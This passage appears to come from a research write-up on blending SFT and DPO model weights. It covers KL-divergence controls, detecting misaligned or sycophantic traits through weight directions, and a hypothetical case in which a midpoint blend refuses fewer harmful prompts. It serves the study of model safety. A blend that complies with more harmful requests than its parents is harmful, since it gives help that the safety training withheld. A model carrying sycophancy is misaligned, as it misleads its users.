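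For DPO, though, a random change of equal length is a very weak control, because it will almost always look harmless. Shiromani used KL divergence to compare how much each released update and a random change of the same length alter a model's next-token probabilities near its starting point. The ratio of the update's effect to the random change's was 378 for Zephyr's DPO update and 22,570 for Tülu 3's. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random change would need to be about 19 times as long for Zephyr and 150 times as long for Tülu 3 to have the same effect on the outputs (derived here).

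A better set of controls includes one random weight change of the same length as the real update and another scaled to give the same KL divergence. Shiromani also keeps the size of every weight's change but randomises its sign, which tests whether the pattern of signs matters. The real DPO updates altered the outputs hundreds to thousands of times as much as these scrambled versions, so the pattern does matter.

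An SFT update makes a stricter control, but scaling a full SFT run's update down to DPO's length would not give a fair comparison. Released SFT updates had a ratio of only about 5, because the ratio falls as training moves the weights further. Shiromani's own short SFT runs came much closer to DPO, which altered the outputs two to four times as much as they did at the same distance. The control proposed here is therefore a separate SFT run from the same checkpoint, ideally on the preferred answers, stopped once it has moved the weights as far as DPO did. If both updates produce the anomaly, fine-tuning in general is the likely cause. If only DPO does, across several seeds, there is a good case that preference training is responsible.

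### Retraining at the matching penalty

Liu and colleagues' comparison with retrained models can serve as a test. If a blend at $\alpha=0.5$ beats both parents, the test is to train a new model from the SFT checkpoint at $2\beta$. If the new model scores as well as the blend, the original DPO run probably moved the model too far from the SFT checkpoint, and the blend undid part of that change. If it doesn't, the benefit comes from combining two models, or the retraining went differently.

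The first step in ruling out the second possibility is to repeat the original run at the original $\beta$. Shiromani repeated the OLMo 2 recipe twice. Both runs ended within 1% of the released model's distance from the SFT checkpoint, and their effect on the outputs per unit of distance was within 4% of the released model's. A simpler DPO recipe from the same checkpoint had about a fifth of that effect per unit of distance, so a model retrained with slightly different settings may be a poor match for the original. More than one seed is also worth using at each $\beta$, because Pollanen's results from single runs can jump between neighbouring settings.

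### Looking for a trait in the weights

Researchers can use weight directions to look for an unwanted trait without finding prompts that trigger it. They fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show the opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get the direction. The cosine similarity between this direction and a training update measures how closely they align. In published tests on models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, the similarity was higher for the harmful updates than for harmless ones, with a few exceptions.

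For blends, this can suggest that DPO added a trait such as sycophancy, which extrapolation would then exaggerate. It can't explain a peak at $\alpha=0.4$. The blend's change from the SFT checkpoint is always $\alpha$ times the same update, so the cosine is the same at every $\alpha$ above zero (derived here).

The measure also needs controls. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, updates from different training recipes had an average cosine of 0.41 with one another just because they shared a starting model and most of their data. When an ordinary fine-tune with the same seed was subtracted, the changes from one recipe had a cosine of only 0.04 between seeds. So a high value may reflect what all fine-tunes have in common, and the trait may still be present when the value is low.

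### A hypothetical dip in refusals

Suppose a researcher blends the weights of an SFT checkpoint and its DPO successor, saves the blends in bf16 and tests them on 500 prompts that ask for harmful help. Both parent models and most of the blends refuse 51% of the prompts, but the blend at $\alpha=0.5$ refuses only 34%. Halfway blending seems to have damaged the model's safety training.

Both endpoints reproduce exactly, but the researcher reads the answers and finds 20 refusals at $\alpha=0.5$ that begin with "I won't", a phrase missing from the keyword list. Counting them raises the refusal rate to 38%.

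In 32 bits, the isolated drop becomes a smooth curve, so rounding made the dip look sudden but didn't cause it. The refusal rate falls from about 47% at $\alpha=0.1$ to 41% at 0.3 and 39% at 0.5, then rises again just as gradually.

The researcher now tests $\alpha=0.5$ on 500 new prompts. On 20% of them, the blend complies and the SFT checkpoint refuses, while the reverse happens on 8%. The blend's compliance rate is therefore 12 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 17. The comparison with the DPO model is similar, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

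A logit blend of the same models also refuses 39% of the time, so the dip in refusals does not require averaging the weights. The path from the base model to the SFT checkpoint has no dip, and neither does an SFT run as short as the DPO update. The best clue is how the answers begin. The SFT checkpoint starts 45% of its answers with "Sorry" and 6% with "I can't", while the DPO model starts 5% with "Sorry" and 46% with "I can't". Both comply in the remaining 49%. If the first word determines whether a model refuses, the formula for logit blending predicts a refusal rate of 39.2% at the midpoint.

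To confirm this, the researcher draws only the first word from a plain mixture of the two models' probabilities and generates the rest with the logit blend. The refusal rate returns to 51%. Three models retrained at $2\beta$ refuse between 50% and 52% of the time. The dip is therefore real, but it comes from blending two models that refuse in different words, and DPO contributed by changing the wording. If the retrained models had also refused only 39% of the time, the likely cause would have been DPO at that penalty rather than blending.
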